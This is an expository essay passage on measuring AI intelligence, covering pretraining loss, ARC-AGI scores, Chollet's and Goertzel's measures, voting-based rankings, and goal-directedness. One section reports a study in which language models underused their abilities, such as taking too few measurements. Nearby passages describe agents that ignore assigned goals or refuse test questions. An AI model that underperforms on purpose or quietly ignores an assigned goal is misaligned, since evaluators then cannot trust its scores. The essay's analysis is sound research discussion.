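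More likely, the scores depend heavily on which type of answer a model attempts. ChatGPT-5.2 could surely copy out a short string of 0s and 1s, and it would have matched ChatGPT-4o-mini's score by copying every sequence. A model that tries for a real formula and makes a mistake gets no credit. The comparison with an ideal system is also weaker than it looks, because the only method with a perfect score of 1 is the one that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use to estimate complexity, and they say it excels by design.

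The paper restricts its main ranking to binary sequences because models did much better on sequences of whole numbers, a result it attributes to memorized formulas. That explanation may be right, but recognizing a familiar sequence is also a legitimate way to predict it. Whether a test should credit prior knowledge is a separate question from whether its tasks are simple.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares language models' predictions, rather than their answers, with those of a simplicity-weighted predictor over 177,591 small programs. All but 444 of the programs belong to the most complex family, but each program in that family has less than a millionth of the total weight, so together they have under 18%. The paper concludes that language models don't predict as Solomonoff induction would. This doesn't make them bad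 predictors of ordinary text or code, where different expectations may work better.

### Pretraining loss

Compression has also been proposed as a way to measure the most advanced AI systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, as training a compressor on a very large body of data. He proposes that AI companies compare their models by how well they predict new text, and use the results to inform shared safety standards.

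*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a language model's log-perplexity, or *loss*, on a text. If the text contains "I really like chocolate", we show the model the first three words and check what probability it gave "chocolate" as the next one. We do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower loss is better. Loss is a goal-averaged measure in which each goal is to predict one token and all tokens have equal weight, so the designer sets the mix of goals by choosing the text.

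OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had held out from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Such small differences add up over millions of tokens.

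In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an AI evaluation organization, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and is now rising by about 17% a year. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would account for the sudden improvement in predictions, but the improvement would still be real.

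The larger problem is that loss measures only the result of pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and work as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss doesn't depend on this stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet anyone who had used both would have ranked GPT-5.2 far higher.

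Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2. A model that treats the word as one token has an average loss of 2 per token, while one that splits it into two tokens has an average loss of 1. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but it wouldn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whatever its other abilities. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) abandoned loss for this reason and compared models trained on different datasets using ten ordinary benchmarks instead.

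### Agreement with informed judgment

These tests tend to agree with informed opinion when they compare systems of the same type and one is larger or has more memory or training. They are much less reliable across types, as the results for people and Q-learning show, and Legg and Hutter wanted a universal scale for those comparisons.

If the results of a universal intelligence test conflict with informed opinion, the test isn't necessarily wrong. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, but later trusted thermometers more, partly because different thermometers gave matching readings. People could come to trust a universal intelligence test in the same way, even when its results are surprising.

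So far, the results of these tests don't agree well. In both the KoLMogorov Test and SuperARC, a model must produce short descriptions that reproduce a sequence. Yoran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-mini performed about equally well overall on the KoLMogorov Test. On SuperARC, o1-mini came second among the language models, while GPT-4o failed on every sequence and tied for last.

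## Alternatives to a simplicity-weighted average

Some alternatives to simplicity weights keep a single score but change what counts toward it. Others keep the same tasks but change how agents are ranked from their results. For each proposal, we can ask who picks the reference world, meaning the tasks and environments used to judge agents.

### Hibbard's limits on size

Hibbard showed that a biased reference machine can make a single environment, such as chess, determine nearly the whole score. His finite measure uses only environments that are finite state machines with at least L and at most H states. The designer gives each size a weight, the weights add up to 1, and all machines of the same size share their weight equally. Each size also has its own time limit, so agents can have longer to learn larger environments.

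The minimum size stops a few tiny machines from dominating the score. Suppose every machine has ten states and two buttons, and each press produces one of two observations and one of two rewards. There are 20 combinations of state and button, each with 40 possible results, so there are 40²⁰ (about 10³²) machines, and no single one can have much effect on the score. The maximum size keeps the list finite, so the weights don't have to shrink toward zero.

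But many of these machines behave identically, and Hibbard notes that counting them all implicitly gives some behaviors more weight. If a machine never leaves its starting state, its other nine states make no difference, so at least one machine in 1,600 always gives the same observation and the maximum reward. Only 362,880 machines, less than 10⁻²⁶ of the total, produce any given behavior that needs all ten states. Weighting machines equally therefore strongly favors simple behavior.

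Hibbard revised the measure after finding that every agent gets the same score if no machine can repeat a state. He describes environments in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on program length, and represents actions and observations as numbers. Short programs that mix arithmetic with if-then rules tend to respond similarly to similar actions, which lets agents learn from experience. Hibbard intends this to make the environments more like the physical world.

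The designer's choice of language determines the reference world, and the limits on program length don't protect against a bad choice. If a one-character command ran chess and ignored the rest of the program, chess would appear at every permitted length. Only the requirement that the language be "ordinary" rules this out. Hibbard's measure is computable and its weights needn't fall steeply, but it doesn't cover every computable environment. Hibbard doesn't consider that much of a loss, since by one estimate the universe holds no more than 10⁹⁰ bits.

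### Goertzel's likely goals and environments

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure for people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialized. His "pragmatic general intelligence" is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T. The weight ν(μ) is the probability of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 if it doesn't. V is the agent's expected success. Goertzel separates goals from environments, and the agent receives its current goal as an input, so it doesn't have to work out what the examiner wants.

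If ν and γ describe the circumstances an agent is likely to meet, the weights become checkable claims about the world. Bizarre environments no longer get substantial weight just because they have short programs. But a thermostat does very well when its reference world is one house and its only goal is to keep the temperature at 20 degrees. To compare the thermostat with its owner, we have to judge both by the same ν and γ, and the result depends largely on which ones we choose.

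An agent's behavior also affects which problems it is likely to meet. An animal that never leaves its burrow has few problems to solve, so weighting problems by how often it meets them would reward it for staying in. We could instead use the circumstances typical of its species, but we would have to decide how broadly to define them. Goertzel's measure reflects the problems an agent faces better than Legg and Hutter's does, but it doesn't put all agents on the same scale, as theirs does.

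A second version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", divides success by the computing resources used. An agent that scores 0.8 with four units of resources gets 0.2, while one that scores 0.01 with a hundredth of a unit gets 1 despite achieving almost nothing. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel's later overview, also suggests treating success and resource use as separate objectives. This avoids that result but no longer gives a single score.

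### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet's objection to measuring skill is that developers can buy it. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become good at almost any task without being good at learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his formula is

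intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The value of a task is how much the examiner cares about it. The other parts are all relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, which we can call the solution:

- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the best short program for the practice examples doesn't supply.
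- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practicing.
- Experience is the useful information it gains from practice, again as a share of the solution.

The full formula also averages over the different courses of practice that could lead to success.

Chollet's measure can distinguish a learner from a look-up table, which no purely behavioral measure can do. Suppose a card game has a generalization difficulty of 0.5, a value of 1 and a solution that takes 1,000 bits. A program that starts with 100 bits of the solution and gains 400 from practice scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. A program that contains a complete table of moves scores 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0) = 0.5, even though it plays equally well.

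However, the score no longer indicates what a system can do now. Someone who learns Portuguese in two months because she already speaks Spanish has high priors, which lower her score. This is reasonable if we want to compare ability to learn, but an employer who needs a Portuguese speaker next week cares about how well she speaks it.

Chollet's formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is uncomputable and depends on the choice of reference machine. The dependence is milder than in Legg and Hutter's measure, because a 500-bit translator changes a length of 100,000 bits by at most half a percent. For a 100-bit solution, though, the choice of machine could still change the shares completely.

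The examiner picks the reference world by choosing the tasks and their values. Chollet chose tasks that people can do with knowledge nearly everyone has. As Pfister and Jud point out, he accepts that many other measures of intelligence may be valid.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to control priors and experience, not to calculate the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, such as "mirror the grid", and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only "core knowledge", such as the existence of objects and basic geometry, and the organizers keep the test puzzles secret.

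The best contest entry solved 21% of the puzzles in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. Shortly after the 2024 contest, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set, at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning contest score of 24% on it in 2025, at $0.20 per task. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later.

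ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games with no stated rules or goals. The agent has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan. ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100%. Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

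The first three columns of scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the last comes from Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 got its perfect score with an adapter that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. The setup also mattered for earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Legg and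 Hutter define an agent to include its memory, so the same model with two setups is two different agents, and both scores can be correct.

None of these percentages measures skill-acquisition efficiency. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and describes the relationship as a key measure of efficiency. But that cost is mostly for computing, while Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. It presumably started with far less knowledge than GPT-6.2 and might rank above it on Chollet's formula, but the leaderboard data can't show whether it would.

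Keeping the puzzles secret prevents memorization, but developers can still tailor a system to the type of test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards using an open model and modest hardware. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single one. Any knowledge of the tasks that these choices build in would count as a prior under Chollet's formula.

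Pfister and Jud object that ARC-AGI's grid puzzles are all one narrow type of problem. A solver can combine a small set of operations in huge numbers of ways and check each combination against the examples before answering. Most real problems don't allow such a check. ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of this objection because an agent has to act to find out what works, but it is still a collection of small games with definite solutions.

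ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the test the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says that real-world tasks make the same demands. High scores on the games can't confirm this claim, because it is about the reference world. GPT-5.6 is an awkward case for the claim because it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet its best score under the standard setup was 7.8%. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says is due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

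### Wang's limited resources

AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score but needs unlimited computing power. The AI researcher Pei Wang thinks working within limits is essential to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite computing power and must respond in time and cope with tasks nobody prepared it for. Hibbard found Wang's case for including limited resources convincing and cited it in support of his own finite measure.

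By Wang's standard, AIXI isn't intelligent, because it never has to decide what to ignore. A program that solves a puzzle by trying every possibility, however long that takes, isn't intelligent either. A modest program that learns from its mistakes and gives its best answer when time runs out is intelligent, even if that answer is often wrong.

Wang's definition needs no weights or reference machine. The system's own history serves as the reference world, because adapting means using past experience to deal with new situations. But the definition has no formula for how well a system adapts or how scarce its resources are, so we can't use it to rank a dog against a language model, though it can help us decide what kind of system to build.

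### Judging agents by their worst result

Someone who distrusts all weights can instead score each agent by its worst result. This seems attractive for safety, since an agent with a high average can still fail at something vital.

However, every agent's worst-case score over all computable environments is zero. Leike and Hutter note that one of these environments is a hell that gives zero reward forever, whatever the agent does.

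Excluding environments where no agent can succeed doesn't fix the worst-case score. Suppose a lock has two buttons and gives the full reward to any agent that presses the right sequence of 20, with no hints along the way. There are about a million possible sequences, each opening a different lock, and an agent's chances of entering each of them add up to at most 1. So for at least one lock, the agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. Longer sequences push the worst case as close to zero as we like, even though for each lock there is some agent that could open it.

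Scoring agents by their worst result can still distinguish them when the list of tasks is short, though one unfair task can then determine an agent's whole score. The designer no longer has to choose weights, but the choice of tasks matters even more.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops a more graded approach, based on a measure Hibbard proposed in 2011. Agents play a prediction game and score higher for beating opponents whose running time grows faster with the number of rounds. Beating opponents with cubic growth, for example, counts for more than beating those with quadratic growth. An unbeatable opponent therefore doesn't reduce every agent's score to zero. The approach directly tests only prediction, though the paper argues that it can indirectly measure more general agents.

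### Dominance

A more cautious rule ranks one agent above another only if the first does at least as well as the second in every environment and better in at least one. The first agent then dominates the second. An agent that no other agent dominates is *Pareto optimal*. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to count in its favor.

Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the test includes all computable environments. Their proof relies on the fact that, for any two policies that behave differently, some computable environment (a "buddy environment") favors the first. The second policy therefore cannot do at least as well as the first in every environment.

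Suppose one agent always presses left, and a challenger starts with left but switches to right if it gets no reward. The challenger does better in many environments, but it doesn't dominate the first agent, because it does worse in the buddy environment. There, the first press of left earns nothing. Pressing left again then earns the maximum reward forever, while switching to right earns nothing forever. A buddy environment is always computable, even if the agent isn't, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action.

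Dominance avoids arbitrary weights and doesn't depend on the reference machine, but it can't even rule out an agent that does nothing. It is more useful when there are only a few tasks, but if two agents were equally likely to win each of ten tasks and the results were independent, one would dominate the other in only 1 of 512 comparisons on average.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander proposes an election between each pair of agents, in which each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earned more reward in it. A lead of 10,000 points counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that any environment has an equivalent one with all its rewards multiplied by 10,000. His method therefore avoids the objection that an average depends on each task's scoring scale.

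Simple majorities can go in circles. Suppose three agents finish in these orders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | X | Y | Z |
| Mazes | Y | Z | X |
| Tracking | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters and at least three candidates, any voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions lets one voter decide everything. But here the voters are environments, and because there are infinitely many of them, some rules can meet the same conditions without letting one voter decide everything.

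Alexander's rule uses a *free ultrafilter*, which is in effect a list of the groups of environments that can win an election. For any group, either it or the group of all other environments can win, but not both. A winning group still wins if more environments join it. The environments shared by any two winning groups also form a winning group, and no single environment can win alone.

These conditions prevent circular rankings, because if X beats Y in one winning group and Y beats Z in another, then X beats Z throughout the overlap, which is also a winning group. Every pair of agents is therefore ranked consistently, and no small set of simple environments can dominate the result as it can in Legg and Hutter's measure.

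No finite set of environments has any influence on the result. Since no environment can win alone, the group of all the others wins, whichever environment we leave out. The overlap of two winning groups also wins, so we can remove a billion environments one by one and still have a winning group. If the list contains no repeats, an agent could do better than its rival in every situation that people will ever face and still lose the election.

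Alexander proves an equally strange result about teams. Suppose a team acts like agent A if the first observation is an even number and like agent B if it is odd. The team always ties with one of its members, even if A is excellent in the even environments and B in the odd ones, which makes the team excellent in both. This is because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning group, and the rest don't affect the result.

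Choosing the reference world means choosing an ultrafilter, and different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander says his method is of no use for actual calculations, so it offers no prospect of a practical test. It is meant for proving general theorems about comparisons of intelligence.

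### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo, one of the designers of the C-test, suggests reporting two numbers, one for how capable a system is and one for how even its ability is across different kinds of task. Suppose we rate the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 10, and the system succeeds at each kind of task up to some level. Its capability is the average of these levels. Its generality is 1 divided by their standard deviation, so it is higher when the levels vary less.

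One system might reach level 5 on every kind of task, while another reaches level 10 on half of them and fails the other half completely. Both have a capability of 5, so an equally weighted average doesn't distinguish them. But the specialist's levels have a standard deviation of 5, so its generality is only 0.2. The other system's levels don't vary, so its generality is unlimited.

Goertzel also defines "intellectual breadth", using entropy to measure how evenly an agent's performance is spread across tasks. In the earlier example, agent A scored 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at mazes, and B scored 0.6 at both. With equal weights, and ignoring resource use, A's breadth is 0.68 bits and B's is 1 bit, the maximum for two tasks. An agent that scored 0.01 at both would also have a breadth of 1 bit, so breadth doesn't imply competence, and it only makes sense to report it alongside capability.

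Scoring capability and generality separately prevents strong performance on one task from hiding failure on another, as it can in an average. But it doesn't produce a single ranking, because one system can be more capable and another more general. Hernández-Orallo's version also needs a scale of difficulty, and choosing one raises the question of the reference world again. A robot that can multiply twenty-digit numbers but can't fold a shirt looks narrow if difficulty is based on what people find hard. If it is based on the amount of computation needed, people may look narrow instead, because they can fold shirts but struggle with the multiplication.

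## Measuring an agent that has goals of its own

In nearly all of these measures, an examiner chooses the goals and scores the agent on how well it achieves them. This only works if the agent adopts those goals. Jessica Taylor's 2025 objection uses the example of a machine that only wants to make paperclips. However capable it was, it would look stupid in a test of making staples or anything else it didn't care about, including human happiness.

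Her objection applies to Legg and Hutter's measure because collecting reward is a fixed goal too. A machine with a different goal may be excellent at achieving it and still collect little reward.

### The assumption that agents want reward

Legg and Hutter admit that in their framework the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, since it always aims to collect reward. They don't consider this much of a limitation, because anything can trigger the reward. A dog may only want treats, but a trainer can make treats depend on almost any trick. Taylor objects that an agent may not want the reward. A dog that doesn't like treats may never perform any of the tricks, however clever it is.

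Υ is defined for every policy, whether or not the agent wants reward, so the paperclip machine has a score too, based on whatever reward its behavior happens to produce. That score could be high if the examiner rewarded it with wire, which it could make into paperclips. But in Legg and Hutter's environments the reward is only a number, and the machine has no reason to care about it. Most computable environments also contain nothing it would recognize as a paperclip, so its goal gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

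Legg and Hutter mention a separate goal system while answering a different criticism, that it is unrealistic to assume the universe limits an agent's total reward. They reply that an agent's reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, not a property of the universe itself. In people, this interpretation happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. This suggests making reward part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. A goal system separate from both the agent and the environment avoids this problem.

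An examiner who included the goal system would have to decide whose goals it contains. People, dogs and finished AI systems already have their own goals, and the examiner's reward signal may not motivate them. Even an examiner who trains an agent from scratch to pursue a certain goal can't be sure it will end up pursuing that goal.

### Every fixed behavior gets the same score

Averaging the paperclip machine's performance over many goals gives it no more credit than a broken machine. Its success when the goal is paperclips doesn't make up for its failure when the goal is staples.

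Suppose a factory can turn a roll of wire into paperclips, staples or scrap. Each goal gives one of these outcomes a utility of 1, another 0.5 and the third 0. There are six such goals, and we weight them equally.

| Goal | Paperclips | Staples | Scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

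An agent that always makes paperclips averages 0.5, as do a jammed machine that always makes scrap and a machine that picks an outcome at random. An agent that is told the goal, accepts it and can produce any of the three outcomes averages 1. An agent that understands the goal perfectly but does the opposite averages 0.

The result holds for any number of outcomes. Let P(o) be the probability that an agent's behavior leads to outcome o, and let U(o) be the utility of that outcome under a particular goal. The agent's expected utility under that goal is Σ P(o) · U(o). If the agent behaves the same way whatever the goal is, P(o) never changes, so averaging over goals only replaces each U(o) with its average. If every outcome has the same average utility, c, the agent's score is

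Σ P(o) · c = c

because the probabilities add up to 1. Neither the agent's skill nor the complexity of the world makes any difference. The paperclip machine might outwit competitors, invent new alloys and run a thousand factories, and it would still score c.

If outcomes differ in their average utility, fixed behaviors can score differently, but the differences reflect the examiner's taste. Suppose the examiner drops goals 5 and 6 because nobody wants scrap. The paperclip machine now averages 0.625 and the jammed machine 0.25. The paperclip machine gains because its goal happens to be closer to the examiner's, and a staple machine would gain just as much.

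This resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, but the cause is different. In Wolpert and Macready's theorem, all search algorithms tie because the values they have seen don't help predict the next one. In the factory everything is predictable, and only the agents that ignore the goal tie. Agents that ignore their rewards also tie in Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version of the Legg–Hutter measure, where they all score c = 0.

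### Ability and willingness

A goal average therefore measures how well an agent responds to goals that somebody else assigns, which takes both ability and willingness. Suppose one agent can always produce the best outcome but tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the assigned goal or make paperclips. Another always tries to follow the goal, but half the time its equipment fails and produces a random outcome. Both average 0.75. Better equipment would help only the second agent, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. The same ambiguity arises when a language model refuses to answer a test question.

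Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

An agent scores 1 if it used its full ability, even if it did the task badly, and 0 if it did no better than chance.

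One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce the typical error for a 10 cm block from 1 cm to 0.25 cm. To find out what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues first ask it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that carefully. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and the simulation predicts 17.25 cm. The model's goal-directedness is its actual gain over random towers divided by the predicted gain, which is 1.5 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.67.

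Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers were still well short of what it could have built.

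These models are now far behind the best ones, but the experiment shows that a model can be more capable than others without being more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when given instructions, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

The method assumes that a model does its best on the short subtasks. If it holds back just as much on those, its predicted score falls to 16.5 cm and its goal-directedness rises to 1. If Taylor's machine ignores the subtasks as well, its predicted score equals the random score, and the formula divides by zero. Everitt and colleagues point out that they assess only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may be pursuing that aim when it stops measuring.

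### Replacing the goal

If the paperclip machine stores its goal in a separate component, we can replace that component and test the rest. With "staples" in place of "paperclips", the machine would use the same planning methods to make staples. Running it once with each of the six goals would give it an average score of 1, which accurately reflects its abilities.

Some programs do have this structure. A typical chess program searches through possible moves and uses a separate formula to judge the resulting positions, so a programmer can make it try to lose by reversing the formula. Taylor doubts that a mouse's brain works this way. She suggests it may contain something closer to a learned estimate of how good each situation is, which mixes what the mouse ultimately wants with what it knows about how to get it.

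She illustrates the problem with an agent that starts at a fork, goes left or right, and then stays on that side forever. It stores one value for each of the three places and always moves to the side with the higher value. The values of left and right can be anything, but the value of the fork has to equal the higher of the two, since the agent can reach either side from there. If we raise the fork's value alone, we get a set of values that no consistent agent could have. To change what the agent wants, we have to change the value of left or right and then recalculate the fork's value. This is easy with three places, but in a system with millions of connected values, it may not be obvious which ones we can freely change.

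A careless change can also make the agent less capable. Taylor gives the example of a modification that makes an agent dig a ditch and fill it in again under certain conditions. If an examiner replaced a goal this clumsily, the test result would reflect the damage rather than the agent's original ability.

Even if we can cleanly replace an agent's goal, the results may be misleading. A machine that has spent years making paperclips knows a lot about wire but nothing about music. If we gave it the goal of composing a symphony, it would start badly, and how well it did would depend on how long we let it learn. The test would provide a useful measure of how well its current knowledge serves other goals, but not of how well it pursues the goal it already has.

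### Scoring an agent by its own preferences

We could instead measure how well the agent achieves its own goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described such a score in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, so each halving of the share adds one bit.

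Suppose a roll of wire could end up in 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and only eight contain at least as many good paperclips as the machine's result. The share is 1/128, so the machine has exerted 7 bits of optimization power. If we ranked the outcomes by staples instead, perhaps 1,000 of the arrangements would be at least as good as the machine's result, and the machine's power would be only 0.03 bits. A staple machine that was equally selective about staples would also get 7 bits on its own ranking. Using each machine's own ranking answers Taylor's objection, because neither machine loses points for ignoring the other's goal.

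The score still depends on how we weight the arrangements. We assumed that they were all equally likely, but they may not be. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that reviews several such proposals, uses a default distribution, which can represent what we expect to happen if the agent doesn't act. If the factory would have produced an equally good result half the time without the machine, the machine scores only 1 bit.

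People often use a different baseline without noticing, which is what comes easily to them. Yudkowsky suggests that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could hardly have found it. He thinks this is one reason people said that AI had made no progress, since many machines fell below that baseline.

A high score doesn't necessarily indicate skill, either. An agent that tried 128 random arrangements and kept the best would typically score about 7 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of attempts. But a brilliant agent with a modest goal would score poorly. If it wanted just one paperclip, and half of the arrangements contained at least one, it could never score more than 1 bit.

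Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits in a single domain. His definition also takes attempts and effort into account. An examiner who wants a single score for all domains still has to choose the domains and decide how much each one counts.

### Inferring what an agent wants

To measure an agent by its own preferences, we have to know what they are, but we can make any process look like a perfect optimizer by choosing preferences after the fact to fit the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands in a random-looking sequence over 30 tosses. If some mind had wanted exactly that sequence, it would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power.

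He fixes this by requiring that the goal help us predict what happens next. Describing the coin's supposed goal takes as many bits as describing the sequence itself, so we gain nothing. But if the paperclip machine achieves 7 bits in each of 100 runs, a 50-bit description of its goal and skill can save us up to 700 bits in describing the results. The goal also has to do better than simpler explanations. If a coin always lands heads, we can predict the next flip without supposing that the coin has a goal.

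MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the same idea into a formula. They ask how much better we can predict an agent's choices if we assume it is pursuing a certain goal than if we assume it acts at random. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at either the left or the right end, and it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

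1. For each possible level of success at getting the cheese, find the most random behavior that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence.
2. Pick the level that best predicts the mouse. Here it is 80%, which gives the mouse's actual choices an average log-probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms.
3. Subtract the result for random guessing, which is −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19.

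A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. When we don't know the goal, we can try a set of possible goals and use the one that gives the highest score.

This method can tell the paperclip machine from the jammed one if we vary the circumstances. Suppose each product has its own lever, and we keep shuffling the levers. The paperclip machine finds the right lever every time, so the goal of making paperclips predicts its choices perfectly. The jammed machine always pulls the first lever, so it produces paperclips, staples and scrap equally often, and no goal concerning the product predicts its choices better than chance. If the levers stayed in place and the first one made scrap, both machines would get the maximum score, because the goal of making scrap would predict the jammed machine's choices perfectly.

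However, goal-directedness and ability differ. A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative. When they enlarged the target area in an experiment on a small grid, even perfect agents scored lower with respect to the official goal, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

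The score also depends on what we assume the agent's goals are about. Any agent that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, since we can suppose that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be very informative. But if we leave out what an agent actually cares about, its score may be misleadingly low.

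A goal may predict an agent's behavior well without being the agent's actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a final result only through an intermediate one, the agent appears at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate result. Suppose the paperclip machine spends today buying wire, and today's choices affect tomorrow's paperclips only through the amount of wire in stock. The machine's behavior today will then appear at least as goal-directed toward wire as toward paperclips.

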